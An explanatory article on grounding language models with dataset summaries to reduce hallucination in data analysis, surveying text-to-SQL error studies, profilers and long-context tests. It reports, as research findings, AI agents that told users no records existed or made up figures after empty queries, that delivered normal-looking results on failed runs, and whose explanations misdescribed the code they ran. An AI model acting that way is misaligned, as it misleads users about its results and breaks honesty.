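# Grounding language models with dataset summaries to reduce hallucination in data analysis

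## What goes wrong when a language model analyses data?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People can use one to analyse data by asking a question in ordinary language about sales, patients or schools, and the model writes code that computes an answer. Usually the model cannot read the whole dataset, so many systems instead give it a dataset summary, a short text containing column names, types, ranges, sample values and descriptions. The summary is meant to reduce hallucination, which is output that the data do not support, such as a nonexistent column, an invented value or a finding nobody computed.

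Models handle text in tokens, each a word or part of one. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its own reply. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, equates 200,000 tokens to about 500 pages of text, and its developer documentation page *Context windows* gives a maximum of one million tokens for some of those models. A dataset can easily exceed that limit. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses a one-gigabyte copy of TPC-H, a standard practice database for business queries, whose largest table has about six million rows and 16 columns. At one token per cell, that table would need about 96 million tokens. Even when the data fits, accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, according to Anthropic.

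A system has to choose what information to give the model. The usual minimum is the schema: the names of the tables and columns, their types and the links between tables. Grounding means giving a model information from the actual data so that it can base its output on that information. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is one way to choose the information. A search step finds passages relevant to the question, and the system gives them to the model along with the question. The passages can be pages of a manual or descriptions of columns.

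### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks how many charter schools a county has. The system sends the model the question together with some text about the data. The model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, or a script in Python, and a separate program runs that code on the full data. The model or a person then turns the result into an answer. Text-to-SQL systems go through these steps once, while a data agent repeats them several times. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a data agent as a system that interacts with the data over multiple steps and refines its actions as it observes results.

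When the model writes its first query, it has seen text about the data but may not have seen any of the data itself. *Blar-SQL* (Domínguez, Errazuriz and Daher, 2023) classifies errors in a random sample of 60 cases from the open model Code Llama. In one example, the model wrote a query as though the column "Charter School (Y/N)" held "Y" and "N", when it holds 1 and 0. A filter on "Y" is valid SQL and names a real column, so the database runs the query without an error but finds no matching rows, and a count of charter schools comes out as zero.

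*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice a similar problem in commercial web services, where a search field accepts only certain words and returns an empty result for any other. In one people-search service, the job level "vp" found 28,417 records and "vice_president" found none, with no error message in either case. The team gave ordinary search tasks to a range of models and examined 94 runs that ended with zero rows. In 41% of them the model told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. In eleven runs the model tried another word but still didn't find the data. Most replies included some hedge, but the user had even less information than the model for working out what had gone wrong.

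This kind of mistake, in which the analysis finishes without an error message but the answer is wrong, is called a silent failure. Data agents seem to usually fail this way. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited 580 runs in which a data agent called DS-STAR had scored zero on benchmark tasks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent had delivered a normal-looking result.

### Code, numbers and written findings

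An analysis produces code, numbers and written findings, and each can be wrong while the others are fine.

Code is the easiest to check, at least when it fails to run. In another case from Domínguez and colleagues, the model's query used columns named "street" and "Code" where the database had "MailStreet" and "CDSCode", which causes an error. The charter school query runs without an error, as does a query that adds up the right column over the wrong group of customers.

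A language model can misdescribe a number that its code computed correctly. *NumTrace* (2026) audits agents that answer questions from financial filings, and checks the value of each reported number separately from what the agent says it measures. Every agent passed the value check on at least 91.6% of its claims in every type of filing. On 13F filings, in which large investors list their holdings, only 65.4% to 82.7% of claims passed the check on what the number measures. The strict scoring inflates this gap somewhat, because it counts an error of scale, such as thousands for millions, as a wrong description and not a wrong value. Even so, an evaluation that checked only the values would have missed most of the errors.

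To write up findings, a model must also draw conclusions from its results. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents multi-stage analyses in which the evidence sometimes turns out to be invalid and the agent should stop. Experts audited a sample of the reports without knowing which agent had written each one. When agents should have stopped, they went ahead on invalid evidence an estimated 47% of the time. The sample included only 40 such decisions, so the interval around this estimate is wide, from 31% to 61%.

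The model's written explanation can also misdescribe its code. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a query that counts trial accounts but comes with an explanation that they were left out. A reader who sees only the explanation cannot tell that they were counted.

### Conflict with the data and conflict with the world

Research on hallucination has mostly focused on text, and its main distinction needs some adjustment for data. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates factuality from faithfulness. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with what the user supplied or with the output's own logic. In the survey's example, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central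 Africa, but the model's summary says the passage places it in the mountains.

The second kind matters most in data analysis, and either kind can occur without the other. If a hospital's records contain a typing error, a model that repeats the wrong entry is faithful to the data but wrong about the patient. Conversely, one model in the study by Li and colleagues received no rows and answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies". Even if that is true, it is a hallucination in the sense used here, because the user had asked for a figure from the database and this one came from the model's training.

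In text-to-SQL, a model usually invents what *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) calls "structural references", such as column names, joins between tables, filter values and aggregation rules. It seldom invents facts about the world. "What the user supplied" is also ambiguous here, because it could mean the text in the prompt or the data behind it. If the prompt held only the column name, the filter on "Y" didn't contradict the prompt, and the label "(Y/N)" strongly suggested it. The filter did conflict with the data, which the model had not been shown. A dataset summary is meant to supply that missing information.

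### Six types of text-to-SQL hallucination

Qu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe *Before Generation, Align it!* as the first systematic study of hallucination in text-to-SQL. They split the task into schema linking, where the model picks the tables, columns and values that the question needs, and logical synthesis, where it assembles them into a query. They identify three types of hallucination in each stage.

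| Type | Share | What the wrong query does in their example |
|---|---|---|
| *Schema-based* | | |
| Schema contradiction | 30% | Looks for a card set's translation language in a table that has no such column |
| Attribute overanalysis | 49% | Returns name and height when the question asks which player is tallest |
| Value misrepresentation | 24% | Filters on "blue" and "M" where the data have "Blue" and "Male" |
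| *Logic-based* | | |
| Join redundancy | 15% | Brings in a third table when two are enough |
| Clause abuse | 25% | Adds a grouping step that the question does not call for |
| Mathematical delusion | 17% | Calls a DIVIDE function, which the model made up, to get a percentage |

The shares add up to 160% because the categories overlap. One query can both name a column that does not exist and group its results needlessly. Qu and colleagues do not describe their sample or how they labelled it, so the percentages are best read as a rough ordering. They also distinguish hallucinations from errors. A query that joins an unnecessary table may still return the right rows, and an evaluation that compares results will mark it correct.

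The ranking of hallucination types depends on how they are counted. *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (Moore, Verma and Dutt, 2026) applied the same six types to five models from 2023 to 2025, using fixed rules that compare each query with the schema and with a reference query. Schema contradiction and clause abuse were the most common types, whereas Qu and colleagues found attribute overanalysis to be by far the most common. But the rules are crude. An extra AND in the query can count as clause abuse, and a wildcard that selects all of a table's columns can count as a schema contradiction even if every column exists. Nobody has checked the labels against human judgement on any scale.

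### Which of these could a dataset summary prevent?

The clearest case is schema contradiction, where a query conflicts with the database's actual tables and columns. Mishra and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write 500 queries for their TPC-H database without a schema, and 488 failed to run. In a sample of 50 failures, 41 used a table or column that did not exist and seven attached a real column to the wrong table. A schema can reduce these mistakes because the model no longer has to guess the tables and columns. With a hand-written schema in the prompt, 475 of the 500 queries ran.

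Value misrepresentation is also preventable, but a schema will not prevent it. *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a question about late orders from California. The database stores the state as "CA", and an order counts as late when its shipping date falls after the required date. A schema gives the column's name and type but neither of those facts. A summary could supply the first through sample values and the second through a written description. For the charter school column, listing the two values 0 and 1 would be enough.

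Filters on longer columns are harder to check because a model may see only some of the values. Yan and colleagues point out that if a complete list of a column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", a filter on "United States" must be wrong. If the list is only a partial preview, "United States" may still appear elsewhere in the column. A few sample values can show a model the column's format without showing whether the column contains the value needed for the filter.

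Dataset summaries can do little to prevent attribute overanalysis, the largest category. If someone asks for the tallest player and the model gives the height as well as the name, the height column is real and its values are fine. Even a perfect description of the table would not show that the person wanted only a name, because that depends on the question or on the benchmark's conventions. This error is also the least harmful of the six, since few people would be misled by seeing the height too.

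A dataset summary might help with some logic-based errors but not others. Listing the links between tables might prevent a redundant join by showing the model that two tables connect directly. Clause abuse comes from misreading the question, so a summary would help little. The made-up DIVIDE function is a mistake about SQL, so naming the database product and its syntax in the prompt might help, but describing the data would not. The results from Mishra and colleagues fit this division. Once the model had the schema, 475 of its queries ran, but 165 of those still returned the wrong answer. Among the queries from their own automated system that ran but returned wrong answers, they found totals taken over the wrong groups, tables joined on the wrong keys, and conditions dropped or reversed.

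A good summary directly addresses the remaining two of the six types, schema contradiction and value misrepresentation. In the figures from Qu and colleagues, these make up 54 of the 160 percentage points, about a third of all the labels. Other breakdowns suggest that errors of this kind make up a larger share. BIRD is a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark built on large, realistic databases. In its creators' error analysis, cited by Domínguez and colleagues, 41.6% of errors were attributed to wrong schema linking and 40.8% to misunderstood database content. Tian and Zhang classified failures on BIRD from six more recent models and attributed 41.3% to misreading the database, 24.8% to misreading the question and 33.9% to writing the query badly. They used another language model as the judge, and it agreed with a manual check 88% of the time.

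These errors also appear in newer, harder tests. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), a benchmark of database queries that themselves call AI functions, examined questions that every strong model got wrong. The models used the wrong tables or columns in 57% of these questions and had wrong or missing filters in 47%, often making both errors together. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) likewise found queries that ran successfully but returned only zeros, blanks or nothing, often because the model had too little awareness of the values in the data. A reasonable guess is that between a third and a little over half of text-to-SQL mistakes involve facts about the database that someone could have written down in advance, though each of these studies counts something different.

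The reasoning is more tentative for numbers and written findings. A description of what a column measures, and in what unit, is directly relevant to the labels that agents got wrong in *NumTrace*. But a model cannot tell from a list of columns that a statistical test was invalid, and the list does nothing to make the model describe the query it ran accurately.

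## What is in a dataset summary, and how is it built?

Dibia (2023) explicitly stated the idea of a dataset summary in the paper on LIDA, a Microsoft Research tool that produces charts from datasets. To reduce hallucination, LIDA gives the model a compact summary of what an analyst would need to know to understand the dataset. It then uses the summary to propose questions worth plotting and to write the code for the charts.

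LIDA builds the summary in two stages. First, fixed rules extract each column's type, minimum and maximum, number of unique values and a few random non-blank values. The result is a profile, the part of a summary that a program computes directly from the data. The optional second stage is a form of enrichment, which means adding descriptions of what the data mean. A language model or the user describes the dataset and its columns and labels the kind of thing each column holds. In a table of cars, for example, the rules can find the range of a column of numbers, and enrichment adds that the numbers are miles per gallon.

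A maximum in a profile is correct whatever the column means, provided it was computed from every row. But a model's description of the column is a guess based on names and values, so it can itself be a hallucination.

Later systems have kept this division. *AgentNLQ* (2026) first collects the number of missing and distinct values, some example values, and the keys, which are the columns that identify rows and link tables. A model then combines these with business rules from the user into a dense description. AgentNLQ automates this because, according to the paper, real databases usually lack the extensive documentation that public benchmarks have, and writing it by hand takes someone who knows both the subject and the database. Shkapenyuk, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Metadata Extraction for Text-to-SQL*, likewise report from decades of experience that the hardest part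 of developing a query is understanding what the database contains.

### How a profiler works

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a much more thorough profiler in *ProSPy*. They noticed that data agents exploring a database tend to repeat the same steps: they work out what each column is for, look at its values, and unpack any fields that contain other fields. ProSPy replaces these steps with a fixed set of SQL queries that need only the table names. It profiles each database once and reuses the result for every question.

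The profiler starts with each column's name, its declared type and whether it may contain blanks. It sorts the declared types into eight families: text, integers, decimals, dates and times, true/false values, binary data, nested data and geographic data.

Declared types can be misleading, so the profiler then tries to work out what each column really holds:

1. **Identifiers.** If a column's name contains a token such as "id", the profiler samples its values. When most of them are unique, it treats the column as an identifier and skips the usual statistics, since the average of a set of order numbers means nothing.
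2. **Hidden dates.** It tests text columns against a list of common date formats. It does the same for integer columns, but only if the name contains a word such as "time", "date" or "stamp". The format must fit a sample of values and also the column's minimum and maximum, which helps to rule out chance matches.
3. **Hidden numbers.** It tries to convert the remaining text columns to numbers.
4. **Categories.** It treats text or integer columns as categories if they have few distinct values and none of the values is very long.

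The statistics depend on the column's type. For numbers, the profiler computes the minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation, and for dates it finds the earliest and latest. For categories, it lists the most common values with their frequencies, and for true/false columns it computes the share of each value. For every column, it also records the number and share of missing values and a few preview values. It cuts each preview value to 300 characters so that long text, such as reviews, cannot fill the prompt.

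Nested data need an extra step. Suppose each order contains a list of items and each item has a price. The profiler merges the prices of all the items into a single path and profiles it like an ordinary column. The model then gets the range of prices without processing the raw records.

Computing exact statistics takes too long on very large tables, so the profiler uses a sample for those. This weakens the guarantee that a profile is correct, because a sample can miss the true maximum or a rare category.

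Yang and colleagues print part of the profile for a table of 16,049 payments in Sakila, a practice database about film rentals. The profiler correctly identifies "rental_id" as an identifier, although the database stores it as a decimal number, and reports that 0.03% of its values, about five, are missing. It classes "customer_id" less usefully, as a category with a mean of 297.16. The customer numbers run only from 1 to 599, so they probably repeat too often to pass the test for identifiers. The mean is correct but meaningless, and a model using the profile has to ignore it.

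### Structure, meaning and statistics

No profiler of this kind can determine the unit of a number. *MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an integer column called "money". People familiar with the business know whether it holds US or Canadian dollars, and whether the amounts are in dollars or cents, but the schema rarely records either fact.

Wang and colleagues organise the information that a summary could include into a grid. They call all of it "metadata", meaning data that describe other data.

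| | One column | Several columns | Whole table |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structure** | Name, data type | Links between tables | Name, primary key |
| **Semantics** | Description | Similarity in meaning | Description |
| **Statistics** | Range, format, examples, missing values, distinct values, size | Correlation, similar distributions, dependencies | Number of rows and columns |

Most earlier work focused on single columns. Relationships between columns also matter because large databases often store the same data twice under different names, or have columns that sound alike but differ. MCI-SQL first looks for columns with similar meanings. A language model then works out how to join their tables, and SQL queries check whether the values match. If they do, the system marks the columns as duplicates. Otherwise, it marks them as similar.

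MCI-SQL also looks for dependencies, where the value in one column determines the value in another. For example, if each school district lies in one county, the district determines the county, but one county can have many districts. This information can help a model decide whether to remove duplicates before counting.

The system turns the selected information into ordinary sentences. For a column called "ViewCount", it writes that the number is how often people have viewed a post, that a higher number means a more popular post, and that values range from 1 to 175,495. It also lists two typical values and adds that different posts can have the same count. Wang and colleagues leave some parts of the grid, including row counts and missing values, out of their summaries because adding them lowered accuracy in their tests.

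Many company databases never declare the links between their tables. Helwig (2026), in *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone*, tested ways of recovering these links on ten BIRD databases with 103 declared links. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found all 103 using only column names and types. It also proposed four undeclared links, which turned out to be real. The databases are public, so the model may have seen them in training.

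When Helwig replaced the names with meaningless ones, the model found no links. A program can still compare the values. If nearly every value in one column also appears in a second column whose values are unique, the first column may refer to the second. This method found 99% of the declared links, but it also proposed 655 undeclared pairs. Small whole numbers cause many of these false matches because they appear in almost any numbered list.

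A dataset summary is cheap to build. Wang and colleagues report that building the metadata for one database took about 3,700 seconds, just over an hour, and cost $0.23. Nearly 90% of the time went to indexing values, so that the system could find examples later, and searching for dependencies. Most of the money, $0.14, paid for a model to describe the format of values in text columns. Answering a question took about 92 seconds and cost $0.10, so the metadata cost about as much as two or three questions. The $0.23 excludes column descriptions, which came from an earlier system. Helwig's system, which does write them, cost about $0.0027 per column.

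### An example: a sales table

Consider an invented table of 50,000 sales with eight columns. A summary of it might look like this, with an asterisk marking information that a person or a model added to the profile:

```
TABLE sales: 50,000 rows, 8 columns
  * one row per sale
sale_id: integer, identifier, 50,000 distinct, none missing
customer_id: integer, links to customers.customer_id, none missing
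sale_date: integer holding a date (YYYYMMDD),
    20240101 to 20251231, none missing
status: integer, all values: 1 (93.8%), 0 (6.2%), none missing
  * 1 = completed, 0 = cancelled
amount: integer, 199 to 489900, mean 7450, none missing
  * price paid, in US cents
region: text, all values: N (31%), S (26%), E (24%), W (19%),
    none missing
channel: text, all values: web (58%), store (37%), phone (5%),
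    none missing
rating: integer, 1 to 5, mean 4.1, 31,000 missing (62%)
  * customer's score, blank if the customer gave none
```

Besides discouraging invented column names such as "revenue" or "order_date", the lines can prevent more specific errors:

| Line | Error it can prevent |
|---|---|
| sales | Counting rows to find the number of customers |
| sale_id | Treating the numbers as quantities and averaging them |
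| customer_id | Joining the customers table on the wrong column |
| sale_date | Doing arithmetic on dates as if they were ordinary numbers |
| status | Filtering on "completed", which matches nothing, or counting cancelled sales as revenue |
| amount | Reporting revenue 100 times too high |
| region | Filtering on "North" where the data have "N" |
| channel | Filtering on "online" where the data have "web" |
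| rating | Presenting 4.1 as the average opinion of all buyers, or counting blanks as zeros |

Several of these errors would produce wrong results without any warning. Subtracting 20240131 from 20240201 gives 70, although the dates are one day apart. A program that read the dates as seconds since the start of 1970, a common way of storing times, would place every sale on the same day in August 1970. The amounts add up to 372.5 million, but they are in cents, so the total is about $3.7 million. If blank ratings counted as zeros, the average would fall from 4.1 to about 1.6.

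As with the charter school column from Domínguez and colleagues, listing the values 1 and 0 would keep a model from filtering on a word, but it would not show which number means "completed". A model might guess correctly here because 1 is much more common, but in many computer systems 0 is the code for success.

A profiler like ProSPy's could compute most of the lines that have no asterisk. It would check whether the integers in "sale_date" are dates because the column's name contains "date". If the column were called "sold_on", the profiler would skip this check, and the summary might give an average date of about 20 million. The values also wouldn't show that the amounts are in cents, since a range of 199 to 489,900 would make sense in dollars for a company that sells machinery.

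### How accurate are descriptions written by models?

The lines with asterisks are useful only if they are correct. In *Synthetic SQL Column Descriptions and Their Impact on Text-to-SQL Performance*, Wretblad, Holmström and colleagues (2024) had six then-current models describe 798 columns from BIRD, giving each model the schema and some example rows. Two annotators then compared the models' descriptions with corrected reference descriptions. A perfect description scored 4, one with unnecessary information 3, one with missing information 2, and an incorrect one 1.

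The team also sorted the columns by how much information the database gave about their meaning. The table shows the average scores for three of the models.

| Type of column | Share of columns | GPT-4o | Command R+ | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear from the schema | 47% | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.24 |
| Clear from the schema and the data | 23% | 3.66 | 3.28 | 2.84 |
| Ambiguous even with the data | 27% | 3.46 | 2.46 | 2.04 |
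| Impossible without outside knowledge | 2% | 1.93 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

A column called "birth_date" in a table of clients needs no explanation. One called "rank" in a table of motor races ranks each driver's fastest lap, but the name could also refer to the final or qualifying position. The hardest group includes a column called "A11" in a table of Czech districts, with values such as 12541 and 8507. A profile can give its range, but neither the name nor the numbers show what it measures. For columns like this, at least three quarters of Command R+'s ratings were "incorrect".

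Across all columns, annotators marked 3.9% of GPT-4o's descriptions as incorrect, compared with 7.7% to 22% for the other models. GPT-4o had an unfair advantage because it had helped write the reference descriptions. The difficulty labels are also somewhat subjective. The paper's appendix reports that the annotators initially agreed on only 53% of them and settled the rest through discussion.

Annotators rated only 40% of the human-written descriptions that came with BIRD as perfect. Another 39% were partly correct, 18% were missing, and 2% were wrong. Most of the models always gave a description, but they were wrong more often than the human documentation.

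Ideally, a model would leave a column's description blank when it cannot determine what the column means. Wretblad and colleagues told the models to do this, but only GPT-4o ever did. It left blank only 29 of the 235 descriptions in the two harder groups, and another 25 in the two easier groups.

### Describing columns without their names

Helwig tested newer models on a harder version of the same problem. He replaced the column names in the same BIRD databases with meaningless ones and asked the models to describe the columns based on their values. He scored each model by the share of important words in BIRD's documentation that it recovered.

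Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.60 on descriptions when it could see the original names and 0.15 when it could not. Even a good description does not score 1, because it can express the same meaning as the reference in different words. Answers that a separate judge rated as fully correct averaged only 0.55, so 0.60 is a good score, and the drop to 0.15 suggests that the model had relied mostly on the names. However, the reference is imperfect, because it is the same documentation that Wretblad and colleagues found was often incomplete.

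Helwig's own system, Rosetta, first runs a profiler that looks for structure in a column's values, checking, for example, whether they follow the pattern of an email address or pass the arithmetic test built into payment card numbers. A model then uses this evidence to either describe the column or recommend that a person review it. On 680 columns without names, Gemini described 94% when used directly but only 42% within Rosetta. The descriptions it gave scored higher within Rosetta, at 0.33 compared with 0.24.

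The improvement came from skipping difficult columns. On the 203 columns where both versions gave a description that Helwig could score, the model alone scored higher, at 0.42 compared with 0.34. Skipping columns still led to fewer false statements. For every 100 columns, Rosetta produced 4.0 descriptions that contradicted the documentation, compared with 7.5 for the model alone.

This caution depended on the model. When Helwig switched to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Rosetta described 82% of the columns, but some of the new descriptions were plainly wrong. It described football players' heights as their body weight in kilograms, and an identifier for superheroes as an hour of the day. Both models received the same kind of evidence from the profiler, but Claude guessed much more readily.

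Helwig then coded a rule that rejects a description if the profiler found no structure in the column's values. With Claude, the share of described columns fell from 82% to 39%, and the average score rose from 0.21 to 0.26. The rule rejected 295 descriptions, including some that were correct. It makes the system more cautious with any model, but the remaining descriptions still need checking.

Codes raise a similar problem, so a summary may need to explain individual values as well as columns. Helwig asked the models to interpret codes from a simulated clinical database after removing its code dictionary. Gemini correctly interpreted 128 of 134 ICD-9 codes, which belong to a widely published system for classifying diagnoses. It declined to interpret any of the 44 NDC codes, which identify drug products and are essentially arbitrary numbers. Claude did almost as well on the diagnoses but attempted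 nearly all the drug codes and got about nine in ten wrong. For example, it interpreted the code for a reflux medicine as a drug for high blood pressure when used without Rosetta.

### Where else can descriptions come from?

When a column's name and values do not reveal what it means, that information must come from another source. Wretblad and colleagues propose letting a model describe the clear columns and asking an expert about the rest. This would keep manual work small, but it requires reliably identifying the unclear columns, which GPT-4o did not do.

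Past queries are another source. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) gives a model a table's name and representative queries that people have run on it. The model then infers the table's purpose, each column's meaning and likely type, the keys, and the usual joins and filters. In the sales example, a query that divides "amount" by 100 before reporting dollars would be strong evidence that the column holds cents. If the company's revenue reports always filter on a status of 1, that would suggest that 1 marks a completed sale. Old queries can contain mistakes too, but they show how people who knew the data used it, which a profile of the values cannot.

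## How much data fits in the context, and what does a short summary lose?

A system can use only part of the context window to describe the data, and that part is its token budget. Dibia says LIDA's summaries are kept short because language models have a "limited context token budget". LIDA mainly used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, whose windows held a few thousand tokens at the time. Some models now accept about a million tokens, so perhaps they could read the whole table.

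### The sales table in tokens

The invented sales table has 50,000 rows and eight columns, or 400,000 cells. One token per cell would be too low an estimate, because the model also reads the commas between cells, and long numbers usually take several tokens. A typical row might look like this:

```
48213,20417,20250614,1,7450,N,web,4
```

If each token covers up to three digits, a row with all eight values takes about 21 tokens: 13 for the values, seven for the commas and one for the line break. Most rows have no rating, which lowers the average to about 20 tokens per row, or about one million for the table.

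A published measurement gives a similar figure. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 15,000 web addresses with 910,000 characters and about 500,000 tokens, or 1.8 characters per token. At that rate, the sales table's 1.75 million characters would take about 960,000 tokens. The table's summary has about 700 characters and takes roughly 250 tokens, about 4,000 times fewer than the full table.

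| | Full table | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | About 1,000,000 | About 250 |
| Input cost per question, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.002 |
| Input cost per question, GPT-6 Astra | Does not fit | $0.0025 |

These costs use the prices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens but accepts at most 922,000 as input, so about 45,000 of the 50,000 rows would fit. That prompt would cost $18 because OpenAI doubles the input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens. In May 2026, Google also charged twice as much per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000 tokens. Tirmazi and colleagues give the window of Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, as one million tokens. The table would fill a window of that size and leave no room for the question.

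Caching makes repeated questions much cheaper because the provider keeps its processed copy of a text and charges less when later prompts reuse it. With Claude Fable 5.2, reading a million cached tokens costs $0.20. Cost is therefore not a strong objection for a table of this size if people ask many questions in quick succession. Size is still an obstacle for larger tables, such as the biggest one in the TPC-H database, which has an estimated 96 million tokens and would need a context window about 100 times as large.

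### Counting over long inputs

A table that fits in the context window is useful only if the model can work with it accurately. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this with tasks that resemble simple data analysis. Each task fills the context with short texts, such as phone messages or news items, each with a date and a user number. The model must sort the texts into categories and answer a question about all of them, such as how many are spam, which category a certain user wrote most often, or whether the mix of categories changed after a given date.

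Each text was easy to categorise on its own. The team had already removed any that two weaker models both got wrong. There were 400 questions at each length, and scores fell steeply as the input grew:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

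A 128,000-token context holds around 2,400 texts of about 50 tokens each, far fewer than the 50,000 rows of the sales table. The scoring is lenient by an analyst's standards, since a count that is off by one still gets 0.75 points and one that is off by five gets 0.24.

Most of the models' difficulty lay in finding the relevant entries and adding them up, rather than in categorising the texts. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by writing the correct category next to each text, which made the input much more like a table with a finished "category" column. The scores of the four models they tried rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points.

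Models lost points for missing answers as well as wrong ones. With 256,000 tokens of input, Gemini 3 Pro gave no answer to 45% of the questions because it reached its output limit while still reasoning. GPT-5.2 often declined to answer, attempting 32% of the questions at that length and getting 52.8% of those right. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 therefore scored lower overall, but it was safer for someone worried about false numbers because it gave wrong answers to about 15% of all the questions, compared with about 46% for GPT-5.

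These closed models are about a year old, and newer ones may count better. There is some evidence that they can at least find single items in very long inputs. When Tirmazi and colleagues put all 15,000 web addresses, about half a million tokens, in the context of Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, and asked whether particular addresses were on the list, it was wrong only 2% of the time. But counting how many addresses are of a certain kind is a different task.

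### Reading large tables

Accuracy also falls in experiments on actual tables as the tables get longer. In *RUST-BENCH* (2025), three models became steadily less accurate as tables grew from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens, with the sharpest losses beyond 35,000 to 50,000, even though models of that period typically had context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. In *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 28.9% on long, cleanly structured tables. Text-to-SQL systems remained competitive on those tables because a database did the computing, but they did badly on long tables that mixed structured columns with free text, where one system's accuracy fell to 25%.

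Width matters as well as length. *MMTU* (2025) hid a simple fact in one cell of a table and asked models to find it. Accuracy fell below one half when the table had more than 25 columns. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) found that a model could still read out a chosen column without loss from a table with 60. The model had more trouble combining columns to predict a missing label, and it was the only one of nine prediction methods whose performance fell as columns were added. Newer models may therefore have largely overcome the problem of finding a value in a wide table, while still finding it hard to reason across many columns.

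*TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model does better with a large piece of the table or a few computed figures. Its system chooses the evidence for each question. If the question calls for a calculation, a program computes statistics from the full table, such as the number of rows that meet the question's conditions. Otherwise, the system mainly selects rows. The team tested it with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on 299 questions about 55 tables, each with at least 10,000 rows.

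| What the model received | Average prompt, in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning of the table | 23,479 | 9.0% |
| Selected rows and column summaries | 1,931 | 20.1% |
| Computed statistics or selected rows, depending on the question | 969 | 35.8% |

The shortest prompt worked best, but this comparison cannot show why the longest one failed, because the first rows of a 100,000-row table usually don't contain the whole answer, however well the model reads them. Bolourani and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 45 questions, giving the model every row needed to answer each one. Qwen2.5-7B answered 40% correctly from the rows alone and 80% when the prompt also included computed statistics.

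The doubling in the second test is less impressive than it looks, because 41 of the 45 questions asked for a count and the added statistics could contain the answer. Copying a number is easier than counting rows, though that is also why a profile is useful. The benefit was much smaller for Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size, whose score rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. The largest models might gain even less when all the relevant rows are in the context.

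### Compressing a table

Another approach is to shorten the table instead of replacing it with a summary. SpreadsheetLLM, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, combined several ways to do this. One listed each repeated value once, followed by the cells that held it, which saves space without losing any values. Another replaced neighbouring numbers with a label for their format. A model can use the label to work out the spreadsheet's layout, but the numbers are lost.

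LLMLingua-2, also from 2024, works on any text and uses a trained model to delete the less informative tokens. Bolourani and colleagues applied it to table rows that a search had selected for the question, so the difference in accuracy with and without it shows the loss from compression. On 1,200 questions that asked for a particular table entry, accuracy fell in all three models they tested, from 70.6% to 57.0%, from 67.5% to 51.5% and from 86.5% to 61.7%. In a table, a token that looks uninformative may be part of an entry someone needs, such as an order number.

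On the 299 questions about very large tables, however, compression cut the average prompt from 12,399 tokens to 1,517, and accuracy rose slightly, from 12.7% to 16.4%. Those questions more often required a calculation over many rows, and the selected rows were seldom enough to answer them even before compression.

Computed statistics have the opposite weakness, because a figure such as the average price of thousands of cars doesn't give the price of a particular car. On the 1,200 lookup questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.8% when it always received rows and column summaries, but 64.0% when the system favoured statistics.

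### What every short summary loses

Better methods cannot remove this trade-off completely. Suppose two groups of six customers rate a shop from 0 to 10:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10 | 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 |
| Minimum and maximum | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |
| Variance | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Customers who scored 3 to 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Customers who scored above 7 | 2 | 3 |

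A summary with the range, mean, median and variance would be identical for both groups. But a third of group A is lukewarm, while everyone in group B either likes or dislikes the shop. A model that sees only this summary cannot tell which group it describes. If the model reports that opinion is "moderate", it has made up a finding, even though every number it received was correct.

Adding the number of distinct values would separate these two groups, since A has three and B has six, but some other pair of datasets would share the longer summary. A summary of *b* bits can take at most 2^*b* forms. If there are more possible datasets than that, at least two of them must have the same summary. When a question has different answers for those two, a fixed answer based on the summary is wrong for at least one of them.

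The summary of the sales table is too short to record which sales customers cancelled, even if it contained nothing else. Its "status" line gives the share of cancelled sales as 6.2%, or about 3,100 of the 50,000. There are roughly 2^16,800 ways to choose 3,100 rows from 50,000, so recording which ones customers cancelled takes about 16,800 bits. The whole summary has about 700 characters, or 5,600 bits at eight bits per character.

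### How long must a summary be to recognise individual items?

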